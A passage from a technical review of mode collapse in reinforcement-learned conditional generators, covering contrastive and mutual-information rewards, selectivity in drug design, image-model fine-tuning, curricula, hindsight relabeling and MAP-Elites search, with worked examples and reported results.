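*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which it describes as an approximation to forward KL. For each group of outputs to a prompt, DMPO calculates target shares proportional to exp(r/α), where r is an output's reward and α is a temperature setting. With α at 1, four robots with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 would have targets of 18%, 22%, 22% and 39%. DMPO adds a penalty to GRPO based on the squared differences between these targets and the policy's own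 shares.

The policy's shares use the average log-probability per token, so that long outputs aren't penalized for their length. This undermines the claim that perfect matching would make whole outputs appear in proportion to exp(r/α). Take two outputs of 100 tokens whose rewards differ by 0.3. With α at 1, matching the shares requires their average log-probabilities per token to differ by 0.3. Their total log-probabilities then differ by 30, which makes the higher-reward output about 10¹³ times as likely as the other. Perfect matching could therefore produce a very concentrated policy.

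The researchers tested DMPO on optimization problems such as finding short routes between cities. They scored valid solutions relative to those of a standard heuristic and gave invalid ones zero. DMPO averaged 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems with pictures, DMPO averaged 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. On mathematics, DMPO's accuracy was 44.5% and GRPO's was 42.5%.

These tests measure the quality of solutions, from which the researchers infer better exploration. They did not report how many different solutions the model found for each problem, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, so the results are weak evidence of restored variety within a condition. Because each problem has its own graph or map, the higher scores do suggest outputs better suited to the input, but GRPO's outputs were already far from constant. DMPO also compares only the outputs in a group, so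 it makes no correction when every output is G.

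## Can the reward be changed so that a generic output no longer pays?

The reward can be based on how much better an output suits its own condition than other conditions. A generic output suits all conditions about equally, so it earns almost nothing. However, this reward also penalizes a widely useful output even when it is the right one, and in some versions a generator can earn a high reward by repeating its condition back.

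### Subtracting what an output earns elsewhere

The basic contrastive reward is

r(x, y) − the average of r(x′, y) over the other conditions x′.

The table applies it to the running example, with two equally common conditions.

| Output | Original reward, condition 1 | Original reward, condition 2 | Contrastive reward, condition 1 | Contrastive reward, condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
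| S1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Unlike a baseline, which subtracts the same amount from every output for a condition, the contrastive term differs from one output to another, so it can change which output is best.

If all conditions are equally common, a generator that ignores the condition gets an average contrastive reward of zero, whatever it produces. For any other generator, the average equals the drop in the original reward in the shuffling test described earlier, in the version where no output keeps its own condition. Training on the contrastive reward therefore maximizes how much pairing outputs with the wrong conditions reduces the original reward.

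This also removes the early lead that G gets from having the highest average reward, because every output's reward now averages zero across conditions. So while the policy ignores the condition, the average update changes only the conditional scores, not the shared ones. But this does little for a generator that has already collapsed, since its samples are still identical.

A contrastive reward can train the model away from a generic output even when that output is the best one under both conditions. Suppose G has a reward of 1 under both conditions, while each specialist has a reward of 0.6 under its own condition and 0 under the other. G's contrastive reward is still 0 and the right specialist's is 0.6, so training would replace G with specialists whose original reward is only 0.6.

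One remedy is to subtract only a fraction λ of the average. G then gets a reward of 1 − λ and the right specialist still gets 0.6, so G's reward is higher when λ is below 0.4. Another is to give no reward to outputs that score below some floor under their own condition. With a floor of 0.8, neither the specialists nor G would get any reward, so training would not favor G.

The contrastive reward can also favor a generator that uses the condition unreliably. The earlier generator that picks the right specialist 65% of the time scores lower than G on the original reward, but its contrastive score is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, while G's is zero.

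### The version for probabilities

When the score is a log-probability, a similar subtraction gives the pointwise mutual information,

log p(y|x) − log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of y averaged over conditions. (The basic form would average the logarithms instead.) It is zero when an output is no more likely under its own condition than in general. Averaged over a generator's conditions and outputs, with the generator's own probabilities, it equals the mutual information I(X;Y).

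The next table uses invented probabilities for three replies to "What is your name?" and gives the score log p(y|x) − λ log p(y) for three values of λ.

| Reply | Probability after this message | Average probability | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 10% | 10% | −2.3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| "Daniel." | 2% | 0.01% | −3.9 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| "Name Daniel name." | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | −13.8 | −3.5 | 6.9 |

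Scoring by likelihood alone ranks the generic reply first. Subtracting the full log p(y) ranks the garbled reply first, because a very rare reply can score well if it is somewhat more likely after this message than it is overall. Subtracting only part of log p(y) gives the sensible ranking in this example.

### Bland replies in dialogue

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) tried this score in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, using networks trained to imitate movie subtitles and Twitter conversations. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data contained "I don't know", but that phrase and three other stock phrases, such as "Oh my god", made up 32% of the subtitle model's replies. More specific replies ranked lower among the model's candidates. For "How old are you?", for example, the model ranked "I don't know" and "I'm fine" above "Twenty-five".

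Li and colleagues used the new score only to choose replies from a trained model, not to train the model. They found that the subtraction penalized fluent text as well as generic text and often led to ungrammatical replies. One version therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence.

The other version used Bayes' rule to rewrite the score as

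(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y),

leaving out a term that is the same for every reply. A second network, the backward model, estimates p(x|y), the probability of the message given the reply. A bland reply could follow many messages, so it gives each of them a low probability. The researchers generated a long list of candidates and used this score to rank them again.

On Twitter conversations, reranking raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22, and the number of distinct two-word sequences per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges also preferred the reranked replies, although the researchers had told them to favor replies that were specific to the message. The judges' preference is better evidence that the replies suited their messages than the pooled count of distinct sequences is.

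A year later, some of the same researchers used the score as a reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016). They first trained a conversation model with a policy gradient to increase a mutual-information score. They then had two copies of the model talk to each other and trained it further on a weighted sum of three rewards. The mutual-information score had half of the weight. A penalty for replies likely to be followed by one of eight dull phrases and a penalty for repeating an earlier turn each had a quarter.

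| Method | Average turns before a dull or repeated reply | Distinct two-word sequences per generated word |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.68 | 0.015 |
| Reranking by mutual information | 3.40 | 0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning with all three rewards | 4.48 | 0.041 |

The first measure is close to what the model was trained for, since the rewards also penalized dull phrases and repetition. Human judges preferred the trained model's whole conversations 72% of the time and the reranking method's 12%. For single replies, the split was only 40% to 36%. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make conversations less generic, but not how much of the gain came from the mutual-information reward. Li and colleagues also found that the trained model sometimes switched to a less relevant topic.

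If λ is 1, only the backward term remains, so the best reply is the one that makes the message easiest to guess. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used this backward probability as a reward for a model trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. The reward on validation data rose steadily, but training easily settled on replies that just repeated the message.

Zhang and colleagues call this copying a local optimum and suggest that powerful networks can get trapped in one. But a message can be identified almost perfectly from a copy of it, so copying may be close to the best possible output under this reward. If so, a better training algorithm would also lead to copying. The researchers returned to reranking, choosing among 16 sampled replies, which made the wording more varied but slightly lowered BLEU.

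The first section described a robot program that responds to the terrain only by naming it in a comment. That program would exploit the backward reward in the same way, but it would gain nothing from a contrastive reward based on the simulator, because a comment doesn't change how far the robot travels. Subtracting actual performance is therefore safer than rewarding outputs that identify the condition, provided that performance can be measured reliably.

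*Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) also used a backward model during training. It paired the information objective with a second one that discourages replies that vary less than human replies do. The two objectives address separate problems, since a model can find many ways of saying "I don't know", or it can always give the same more informative reply, such as "I like music".

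### Captions that fit many pictures

Li and colleagues point out that image description has the same problem as dialogue. "A man standing in a street" is a correct caption for thousands of photographs, so rewarding correctness does little to make a model's captions more detailed. A contrastive reward can instead depend on whether a second model uses the caption to pick out the right photograph.

The other photographs in the set determine how much detail this reward encourages. Suppose the set contains four street scenes that each show a man. The generic caption identifies the right one a quarter of the time, while "a man in a red coat pushing a bicycle" may identify it every time. If the other three photographs instead show a dog, a beach and a bowl of soup, the generic caption earns the full reward.

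Very similar photographs create the opposite problem. If the four pictures differ only in the number on a distant bus, the caption with the highest reward is about the bus, even if a reader would want to know about the man. Combining the reward with a score for ordinary caption quality limits this effect, as does a smaller λ.

### Molecules that bind to the wrong proteins

In drug design, the condition is a pocket on a target protein. *Delta Score* defines the contrastive score as predicted binding to that pocket minus predicted binding to other pockets, using averages over the molecules generated for each pocket.

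*Rethinking Specificity in SBDD* derives a similar score from the probability of a pocket given a molecule. The derived score compares the molecule's own pocket with the pocket where the molecule binds best. Finding that best pocket requires docking every molecule against every pocket, so the study uses a randomly chosen pocket instead. This takes much less computation, but it can miss a single dangerous interaction.

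The study applied the score to existing generators, which had learned from known pairs of proteins and molecules. Higher values are better in both columns.

| Source of molecules | Predicted binding to own pocket | Own pocket minus another pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Random molecules from the training data | 5.73 | 0.04 |
| TargetDiff | 6.67 | 0.34 |
| DecompDiff | 7.10 | 0.35 |
| TargetDiff's approach with contrastive guidance | 6.82 | 0.55 |
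| Known binding molecules | 6.63 | 1.16 |

DecompDiff's molecules were predicted to bind better than the known ones but had less than a third of their specificity. A developer who looked only at binding would have concluded that the generated molecules were better.

The contrastive guidance in the fourth row acted during generation and left the generator's training unchanged. These generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. A separately trained network estimated how specifically each partly formed molecule matched its pocket, and the gradient of that estimate adjusted each step. About 70% of the improvement over TargetDiff came from stronger binding to the intended pocket, and the rest came from weaker binding to other pockets.

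Ordinary reinforcement learning does not directly encourage specificity. *Fine-tuning Pocket-Aware Diffusion Models via Denoising Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a generator on many pockets with a reward that depends on one molecule and one pocket. If such a reward measures only binding to the intended pocket, it does not penalize a molecule for also binding to twenty other proteins.

**Rewards that include a second protein.** *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (Rajaonson, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine generators on pairs of proteins where a drug should bind to one and avoid the other. It also tested REINVENT, the reinforcement-learning method from the previous section, with a reward that combined predicted binding to both proteins.

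Nearly every molecule docks well in some pockets, so the researchers measured each score against those of 128 ordinary drug-like molecules in the same pocket. The table gives the average difference in this relative score between the two proteins, in standard deviations. A positive number means stronger predicted binding to the intended protein.

| Generator | Designed for selectivity? | PARP1, avoiding PARP2 | BMP2K, avoiding TTK | CDK9, avoiding CDK2 |
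|---|---|---|---|---|
| TargetDiff | No | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| CMD-GEN | Yes | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| SpecLig | Yes | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| REINVENT | Through its reward | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Adding the second protein to REINVENT's reward did not make it consistently better than TargetDiff, which does not use that protein. The two proteins in each pair are related, and there may be few molecules that distinguish them. CMD-GEN and SpecLig did better against a panel of 22 mostly dissimilar proteins linked to side effects. But all methods had success rates near zero on the strictest test, which required a clear preference for the target over every protein in the panel.

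Rajaonson and colleagues also steered diffusion models toward molecules likely for the intended pocket and away from those likely for the other. In effect, this uses the score log p(y|x) − λ log p(y|x′), with a single alternative condition x′. Subtracting the second term at full strength could push atoms into unrealistic positions, much as it had produced ungrammatical replies in dialogue, so they used a λ of 0.2 or about 0.3. One version of this guidance raised TargetDiff's average difference from 0.20 to 1.08 on the first pair of proteins but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.21 on the third.

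*PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) used the difference in docking scores as the objective itself. A molecule counted only if its predicted binding to the target, part of the protein TYK2, was at least as strong as that of deucravacitinib, an approved drug. Without this threshold, a method could succeed with a molecule that binds weakly to the target and hardly at all to anything else.

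Each method could evaluate 3,000 molecules per task, and its score was the largest difference it found. On three held-out tasks, Saturn, which uses reinforcement learning, averaged 3.37. ChemLlama, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, averaged 4.41, and the other two methods averaged 2.64 and 2.05. Reinforcement learning can therefore find molecules with a large predicted preference for one protein when the reward depends on that preference.

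Neither benchmark shows whether a contrastive reward prevents collapse across conditions. REINVENT and Saturn each searched for molecules for one target at a time, so the condition never changed during a search. A direct test would train one generator on many pockets, with and without the subtraction, and compare how well each molecule suited the pocket it was generated for.

### Image models trained on beauty alone

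Developers sometimes fine-tune image generators with an aesthetic score, which predicts how attractive people will find a picture. The score depends on the image and not on the prompt, so the same image is optimal for every prompt, and using the prompt can't increase the maximum reward.

In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, on such a score. They used ImageReward, a separate model trained on human preferences, to check how well the images matched their prompts. The table shows results from an experiment that limited the number of aesthetic evaluations. All three methods include a KL penalty.

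| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Average difference between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and SQDF reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's images matched their prompts far less well and resembled one another much more. Both methods follow the gradient of a learned estimate of the aesthetic score. SQDF, the new method, also gives less weight to the early steps of image generation and reuses earlier high-scoring images. When Kang and colleagues removed the lower weight on early steps, variety and alignment with the prompt both dropped significantly.

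SQDF's result shows that a generator can keep responding to prompts even when the reward does not encourage it to. This is probably because SQDF penalizes KL divergence from a starting model that already responds to prompts. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar penalty at every step of generation, comparing the new model with the starting model under the same prompt. The strength of the penalty still matters, since SEIKO and PPO also had one.

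**Rewards that include the prompt.** The models PickScore and HPSv2 predict which image people would prefer for a given prompt. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on these rewards, using the reward's gradient directly instead of a policy gradient. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the tuned model's images earned high scores but lost the starting model's variety of poses and backgrounds.

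Jena and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the optimal policy gives a single image for each prompt, though that image can differ between prompts because the reward does. A prompt-aware reward therefore addresses collapse across conditions but not within a condition. To restore variety within a prompt, they use the starting model to guide the early steps of generation, which set the overall composition, and the tuned model to guide the later steps, which add detail.

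Kang and colleagues also trained with HPSv2 as the reward, and SQDF again had the best alignment and variety at a given reward score. Their experiments compare training methods under each reward, so they don't show how much a prompt-aware reward helps by itself.

A reward can depend on the prompt without being contrastive. Suppose the reward is a(y) + m(x, y), where a(y) measures beauty and m(x, y) measures the match with the prompt. A beautiful image with a mediocre match could still earn a good reward on every prompt. The full contrastive reward removes a(y), which is the same for every prompt, so training would no longer favor attractive images. Subtracting only a fraction λ leaves beauty with a weight of 1 − λ.

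### Rewards for language models

A developer can make a reward specific without subtracting anything by writing a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt. For the earlier question about preparing a sucrose solution, a rubric might require the correct mass and the correct steps. A stock answer can meet criteria that apply to any question, such as politeness and clear organization.

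A stock answer can earn at most the share of the reward that comes from these general criteria. If they make up 40% of the reward, a polite answer with no content earns 0.4, while an answer that meets all the general criteria and half of the specific ones earns 0.7. If they make up 90%, the same two answers earn 0.9 and 0.95, so the model has little incentive to address the question.

The mechanical-design system *PhyCAD* used task-specific criteria of this kind in training. It did not penalize a design for being useful for other tasks, so a part that met the requirements of two tasks could earn full credit on both.

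Subtraction can also fix rewards that a model can maximize by giving the same answer to every question. For majority voting, a developer could take the share of samples that agree with an answer and subtract how often the same answer appears on unrelated questions. A model that answers "0" to everything would then get a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, while a model with a consistent answer for each question would get close to 1 if its answers rarely repeat across questions. However, consistent wrong answers would still get as much reward as correct ones.

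The side effect depends on how often correct answers repeat across questions. If 5% of the answers to other questions are 0, a correct and unanimous 0 earns a reward of 0.95. On yes-or-no questions with evenly divided answers, a correct and unanimous "yes" earns only 0.5, still more than a "no" would.

With a judge, the developer would also have it score each response against other questions and their reference answers. The stock phrase from the earlier example would average zero, because the judge accepts it equally often on the wrong questions. A correct solution would keep nearly all of its reward, since its answer would rarely match another question's. If the judge also rejected wrong solutions, even a model that solved few problems would then receive a higher average reward than one that always gave the stock phrase. This method requires at least one additional judgment per response.

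In personalization, the condition is the user, and a contrastive reward scores a response by how much more it pleases that user than it pleases users on average. Suppose 80% of users like only answer A and 20% like only answer B. For a user who likes A, the reward is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for A and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for B. For a user who likes B, it is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for A and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for B. Each user's preferred answer still gets the higher reward, but the popular answer no longer has a higher average reward, because both answers average 0 across all users.

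If every user also liked a third answer, C, as much as their favorite, C would earn 1 − 1 = 0 for everyone, so training would favor A or B over it. The subtraction would probably also cancel the reward for accuracy and clarity, since almost every user values them. A developer who wants to personalize responses would need to reward these qualities separately and apply the subtraction only where users' preferences differ.

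## How can the conditions, the starting model and the training data be arranged to prevent it?

The most promising preparation is to train the generator on conditions paired with suitable outputs before reinforcement learning begins. The generator then often produces outputs suited to particular conditions from the start, and it can already tell the conditions apart. Developers can also choose training conditions that require different outputs, but a generator trained on an unusual mix of conditions may do badly on the mix it gets from users.

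### Choosing the conditions

The Sodarace team picked terrains that no single walker could handle, so the generator had to produce different walkers for different terrains to do well. Other developers can look for such conditions by scoring a varied pool of outputs under each candidate condition and keeping the conditions whose best outputs score poorly under the others.

Weighting conditions equally helps when one of them is rare. In the running example, moving from a 90/10 split to equal shares raises the value of conditioning from 0.1 to 0.3. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that such reweighting leaves the best policy unchanged if the policy can fully identify the condition and every condition still appears in training.

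A program can also adjust the mix during training. Researchers call this unsupervised environment design, and they call each training condition a level. Many of these methods favor levels with high regret, which is the best possible score minus the policy's score. A generator that always gave S1 would have a regret of 0 under condition 1 and a regret of 1 under condition 2, so training would shift to condition 2.

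The best possible score is usually unknown, so developers estimate regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation levels. Neither reliably identified the levels that the robot solved only some of the time, and much of the training was on levels the robot had already mastered.

They proposed scoring levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate. This is highest when p is 50% and zero when the robot always succeeds or always fails. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later adopted the same score. The method, Sampling For Learnability, repeats these steps, shown with its default settings:

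1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on each to measure p.
2. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
3. Train for 50 rounds on 256 levels each, half of them from the kept levels and half new random ones.

In single-robot navigation, this method and the alternatives had similar average success rates on random solvable levels. It did better when each method was judged on the levels where that method performed worst.

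For a pass/fail reward, the learnability p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward, which *RAGEN-2* used to filter prompts. It is poor at detecting specialists that have almost disappeared. If only S1 passes under condition 1 and the generator produces it once in 1,000 samples, the learnability is about 0.001, close to the 0 of an impossible condition. Regret would still be high, but calculating it requires knowing that S1 exists.

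*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that when the mix of training conditions changes, the value function must keep up with those changes as well as changes in the policy. In PPO, if it tracked them poorly, the advantages would be less accurate.

### When the training mix differs from real use

Reweighting can hurt when the generator's description of the condition is unreliable. Suppose condition 1 makes up 90% of real use and the description is right 80% of the time. If the two conditions have equal shares in training, the best policy is to give the specialist that matches the description, which averages 0.8, compared with 0.7 for G. This policy also averages 0.8 in real use, but always giving S1 would average 0.9, because most descriptions that indicate condition 2 are wrong.

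Jiang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trains mostly on icy roads. The car can't easily detect ice, so it learns to drive slowly even in fair weather. They tested a version of this problem with a simulated racing car that couldn't see the ice. Their method, SAMPLR, still selects tracks by estimated regret, but it updates the policy on simulated outcomes in which ice is as likely as it would be in real use, given what the car has experienced so far. The table shows average scores on new tracks.

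| How training chose the tracks | Usual amount of ice | Ice on 40% of the track |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 581 | 95 |
| By estimated regret | 543 | 43 |
| By estimated regret, with ice at its usual frequency | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

Selecting by estimated regret alone gave the worst scores because it exposed the car to less ice than the other methods did, not because it made the car too cautious. The method probably favored ice-free tracks because they offered higher scores and therefore more regret. SAMPLR corrected the mismatch, but it needs a simulator that can restart from any state and a good estimate of how often each condition occurs in real use.

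### Supervised training before the reward

A supervised stage trains the generator to imitate suitable outputs for each condition. Suppose that after this stage, the generator gives the right specialist 60% of the time, G 30% and the wrong specialist 10%. The average reward is then 0.81 under either condition, which is higher than G's reward of 0.7. Reinforcement learning therefore makes G less likely from the first update, whereas it made G more likely when all three outputs started out equally likely.

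The supervised stage doesn't have to be very accurate, because the right specialist only needs to be more than 7/3 times as likely as the wrong one.

The mechanical-design system *PhyCAD* was trained in this order and remained responsive to requests after reinforcement learning. Its developers did not train a version without the supervised stage, so their results don't show how much that stage contributed.

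Supervision can also continue alongside the reward. Lee and Oliehoek (2025), in *Conditional Policy Generator for Dynamic Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization*, trained a small generator to choose values for three variables. The valid solutions formed eight separate clusters, and a label given to the generator specified which cluster to use. The reward depended only on whether a solution was valid, so a generator that always used one cluster could have received the full reward.

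A supervised term, whose weight rose gradually from zero, made outputs in the requested region more likely. After training, the outputs closely matched the requested region for all eight labels. Supervision can make a generator's outputs depend on the condition even when the reward does not encourage this. In this experiment, however, the researchers already knew which region belonged to each label, and the network could add up the probabilities of every output in a region. A generator that writes programs would have to learn from example programs instead.

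### Relabeling outputs with the conditions they suit

Hindsight relabeling creates such examples from the generator's own mistakes. If the generator outputs S2 for condition 1, it gets no reward. But S2 is the best output for condition 2, so the developer can save it as an example for condition 2 and train the generator to imitate it.

| Output | Reward under condition 1 | Reward under condition 2 | New label |
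|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |
| S1 | 1 | 0 | Condition 1 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | Condition 2 |

Suppose a generator that ignores the condition produces 100 copies of each output. If the developer divides the copies of G evenly between the conditions, each condition gets 100 copies of its own specialist and 50 of G. A generator that imitates these examples produces the right specialist 67% of the time and G 33% of the time, which raises the average reward from 0.57 to 0.90.

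Relabeling alone does much less for a generator that has nearly collapsed. If 98% of 10,000 outputs are G and each specialist makes up 1%, each condition gets 4,900 copies of G and 100 of its specialist. The right specialist's share rises to 2% and stays there however often the developer repeats the process, because relabeling removes wrong specialists but doesn't favor right ones over G. If the developer also discards outputs that score below 0.8 under their new label, only the 200 correctly labeled specialists remain, and imitating them would teach the generator to give the right one every time. Neither step helps if the generator no longer produces any specialists.

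If one condition gives higher rewards in general, every output can end up labelled with that condition. For example, if all outputs earn 2 more under condition 1, S2 scores 2 there and only 1 under condition 2, so it is wrongly labelled with condition 1. Subtracting each condition's average reward before comparing the scores corrects this.

Scoring every output under every condition takes a lot of computation when there are many conditions. Using a label that the developer can measure directly from the output takes less. The Sodarace team's height labels could be measured this way, but they didn't prevent the tunnel collapse, where the condition was a picture rather than a height.

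### Searching for a specialist for every condition

If the generator rarely produces specialists, a search algorithm can look for them. Multi-Task MAP-Elites keeps the best output found for each condition, whereas the Sodarace team's MAP-Elites search sorted walkers by body shape. *Multi-Task Optimization over Networks of Tasks* (Hatzky, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithm combines two saved outputs, adds random changes and scores the result under one condition. The new output replaces the one saved for that condition only if it scores higher, so a generic output can't displace a better specialist, however well it does under other conditions.

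*Parametric-Task MAP-Elites* (Anne and Mouret, 2024) extends this method to continuous ranges of conditions. The search draws a new condition at every step. Half the time it recombines saved outputs, and the other half it predicts a suitable output from those saved for nearby conditions. Anne and Mouret then trained a small neural network to imitate the best outputs and compared it with PPO on three tasks, allowing each method 100,000 evaluations.

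In the archery task, the condition was the distance to the target and the wind, and the output was the direction of the shot. PPO solved only the easiest cases, where the target was close. The network trained on the search results averaged at least 0.997 out of 1 on 10,000 new conditions in every run.

Anne and Mouret attribute PPO's failure to poor exploration, because about 95% of possible shots get no reward. PPO may also have collapsed to a single aim for every condition. Under the task's formulas, a level shot in still air drops 0.1 meters over 10 meters and 1.6 meters over 40, and the target has a radius of about 0.6 meters. A policy that always aimed the same way could therefore hit near targets and miss far ones. Anne and Mouret did not report whether PPO's aim varied with the condition.

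In a second task, the output was a set of joint angles that brought a robot arm's tip close to a fixed point. The solutions PPO found during training were about as good overall as those from the search, but the network trained on the search results did significantly better on new arms. A network trained this way also beat PPO at choosing how a simulated humanoid should pull open a door, but it scored well below the saved solutions, which the researchers attribute to chaotic contact in the simulation.

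The search used no more evaluations than PPO, and training the network on its results needed no more. The budget was also about the same as in each Sodarace PPO run. Such comparisons are fair when every output receives a single score. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) explains that when PPO trains a walking controller, it gets a reward at every frame, while MAP-Elites gets only one total per episode.

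Larger searches can cover thousands of conditions. Hatzky and colleagues developed MONET, which mainly combines solutions from similar conditions. They used it to search for walking patterns for 2,000 six-legged robots with different leg lengths, using 1 million evaluations, or about 500 per robot. After tuning, the robots traveled an average of 0.96 meters in three seconds with MONET's solutions, compared with 0.73 for Parametric-Task MAP-Elites and 0.53 for Multi-Task MAP-Elites. The researchers caution that small changes in leg length can sometimes require a completely different gait.

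They also dispute the earlier finding that Parametric-Task MAP-Elites beats the multi-task version, suggesting that the parametric version can choose easier conditions. When both methods were tested on the same robot arms, the multi-task version scored slightly higher, 0.772 against 0.747. Anne and Mouret acknowledge that when several conditions share a place in the archive, an easy one can crowd out the harder ones, though they did not see this in their experiments.

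The same kind of search can supply the conditions themselves. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve questions for training a language model.

### Separate experts and mode labels

A developer who knows the conditions in advance can train a separate generator, or expert, for each one. Updates for one condition then can't slow learning for the others, as in Schaul and colleagues' small model. But each expert learns from only its own share of the samples, and an expert that starts out producing mostly G may still be slow to find its specialist. A trained router that chooses among the experts can also collapse by choosing the same expert every time.

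A mode label takes fewer resources because one model is used for all the roles. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), in which the prompt includes a numbered role and the model answers each request once in each of six roles. The reward has two main parts, one for quality and one for how much an answer differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five. An answer earns the second part only if its quality is above a threshold, which depends on the scores of the starting model's answers to the same request.

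The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it without extended reasoning. The average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt rose from 0.16 to 0.42 across four sets of open-ended tasks, although variety hardly changed on the set that asked for ideas for future scientific papers. Average accuracy on seven general tests, with no role in the prompt, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

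Adding role numbers without training had a much smaller effect. Training with the roles but only the quality reward produced less variety than the untrained model did, so a label doesn't preserve variety unless training rewards the model for using it. Rewarding only diversity produced the most variety but very poor accuracy.

MoDA makes the answers to one prompt more varied. The researchers did not test whether it makes answers depend more on the prompt, but it could help keep specialists available. Under condition 1, a quality threshold of 0.5 would let G and S1 earn the diversity reward but exclude S2. One role could then produce S1 while another produced G, and a simulator could pick the better one.

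### Varied starting points

Varying the generator's input is not enough if one approach works for all the inputs. In *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators*, Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues (2026) trained generators to build levels for the puzzle game Lode Runner, mainly by rewarding them for placing gold where the player could reach it. Generators that started from an empty grid sometimes learned to build only a narrow range of levels, so the researchers filled in 10 randomly chosen cells, about 1.5% of the grid, before each training attempt.

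This added only a little diversity and hardly changed the share of playable levels. A likely reason is that the same building strategy succeeded around most of the random cells, so having the generator respond to them would have increased its reward very little.

The researchers also had the generator take its building patterns from three very different human-made levels instead of one, which made the results more diverse but less often playable. Patterns from different levels often did not fit together, and each generated level tended to stick to one style.

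### A generator that became more conditional

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a generator's response to its condition. In *Generate, Track, Improve*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) fine-tuned a model that plans whole-body movements for a humanoid robot. The condition consists of images from two depth cameras, a requested speed and the previously planned motion. A separate controller carries out the plans.

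The robot needs different skills for different terrain, such as climbing stairs or jumping onto a box. On one stairs terrain, the share of attempts in which it chose every skill correctly rose from 0% to about 80%. A person judged 50 attempts for each model and terrain without knowing which model had produced them. The share of successful crossings rose by up to 25 percentage points across the terrains.

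A generator fine-tuned only on stairs could improve its score by favoring stair movements whatever the terrain. A run that mixed boxes, stairs and other terrains is therefore better evidence that the generator chooses movements to suit the terrain, and its choice of skills improved in that run too.

This generator had several advantages over the Sodarace model. It had already learned from 200,000 examples, plus altered copies, that paired camera images and requested speeds with suitable movements. In 20% of the training examples, the researchers hid the previous motion, so the generator had to use the images and the requested speed instead of continuing that motion. The score of 0% came from an unfamiliar arrangement of stairs, platforms and walls, and doesn't mean the generator ignored its cameras.

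The reward also favored plans suited to their particular terrain. It penalized plans in which the body passed through the terrain or the feet missed it, and it added little for speed or for reaching the goal when a plan fit the terrain badly. A movement suited to flat ground would therefore score poorly on stairs.

The researchers also altered the condition while the robot was acting, to bring out movements that the generator would not normally choose, but saved each resulting plan with the original condition. This method tries an output meant for one condition under another, whereas hindsight relabeling changes the label to suit the output. Without the altered conditions, success fell by 4 to 6 points.

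The generator then learned to imitate the saved plans, giving more weight to those that scored better than expected for their condition. Because the plans were saved, a rare good one could be used for several updates. When the researchers gave all the plans equal weight, training failed badly, so imitation alone does not explain the improvement.

For comparison, PPO was used to train a second network that adjusted the generator's plans. PPO used more than 160 times as much data as the main method, but its success rate was still about 13 points lower when training stopped. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because PPO trained an added network while the main method updated the generator itself. PPO also had to explore by adding random noise to nearly 3,000 numbers in each plan, which rarely produces a coherent movement.

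Olkin and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning with a generator that had never learned to connect images with movements. Their results therefore show that reinforcement learning can correct and strengthen an existing response to the condition, but not that it can create one.
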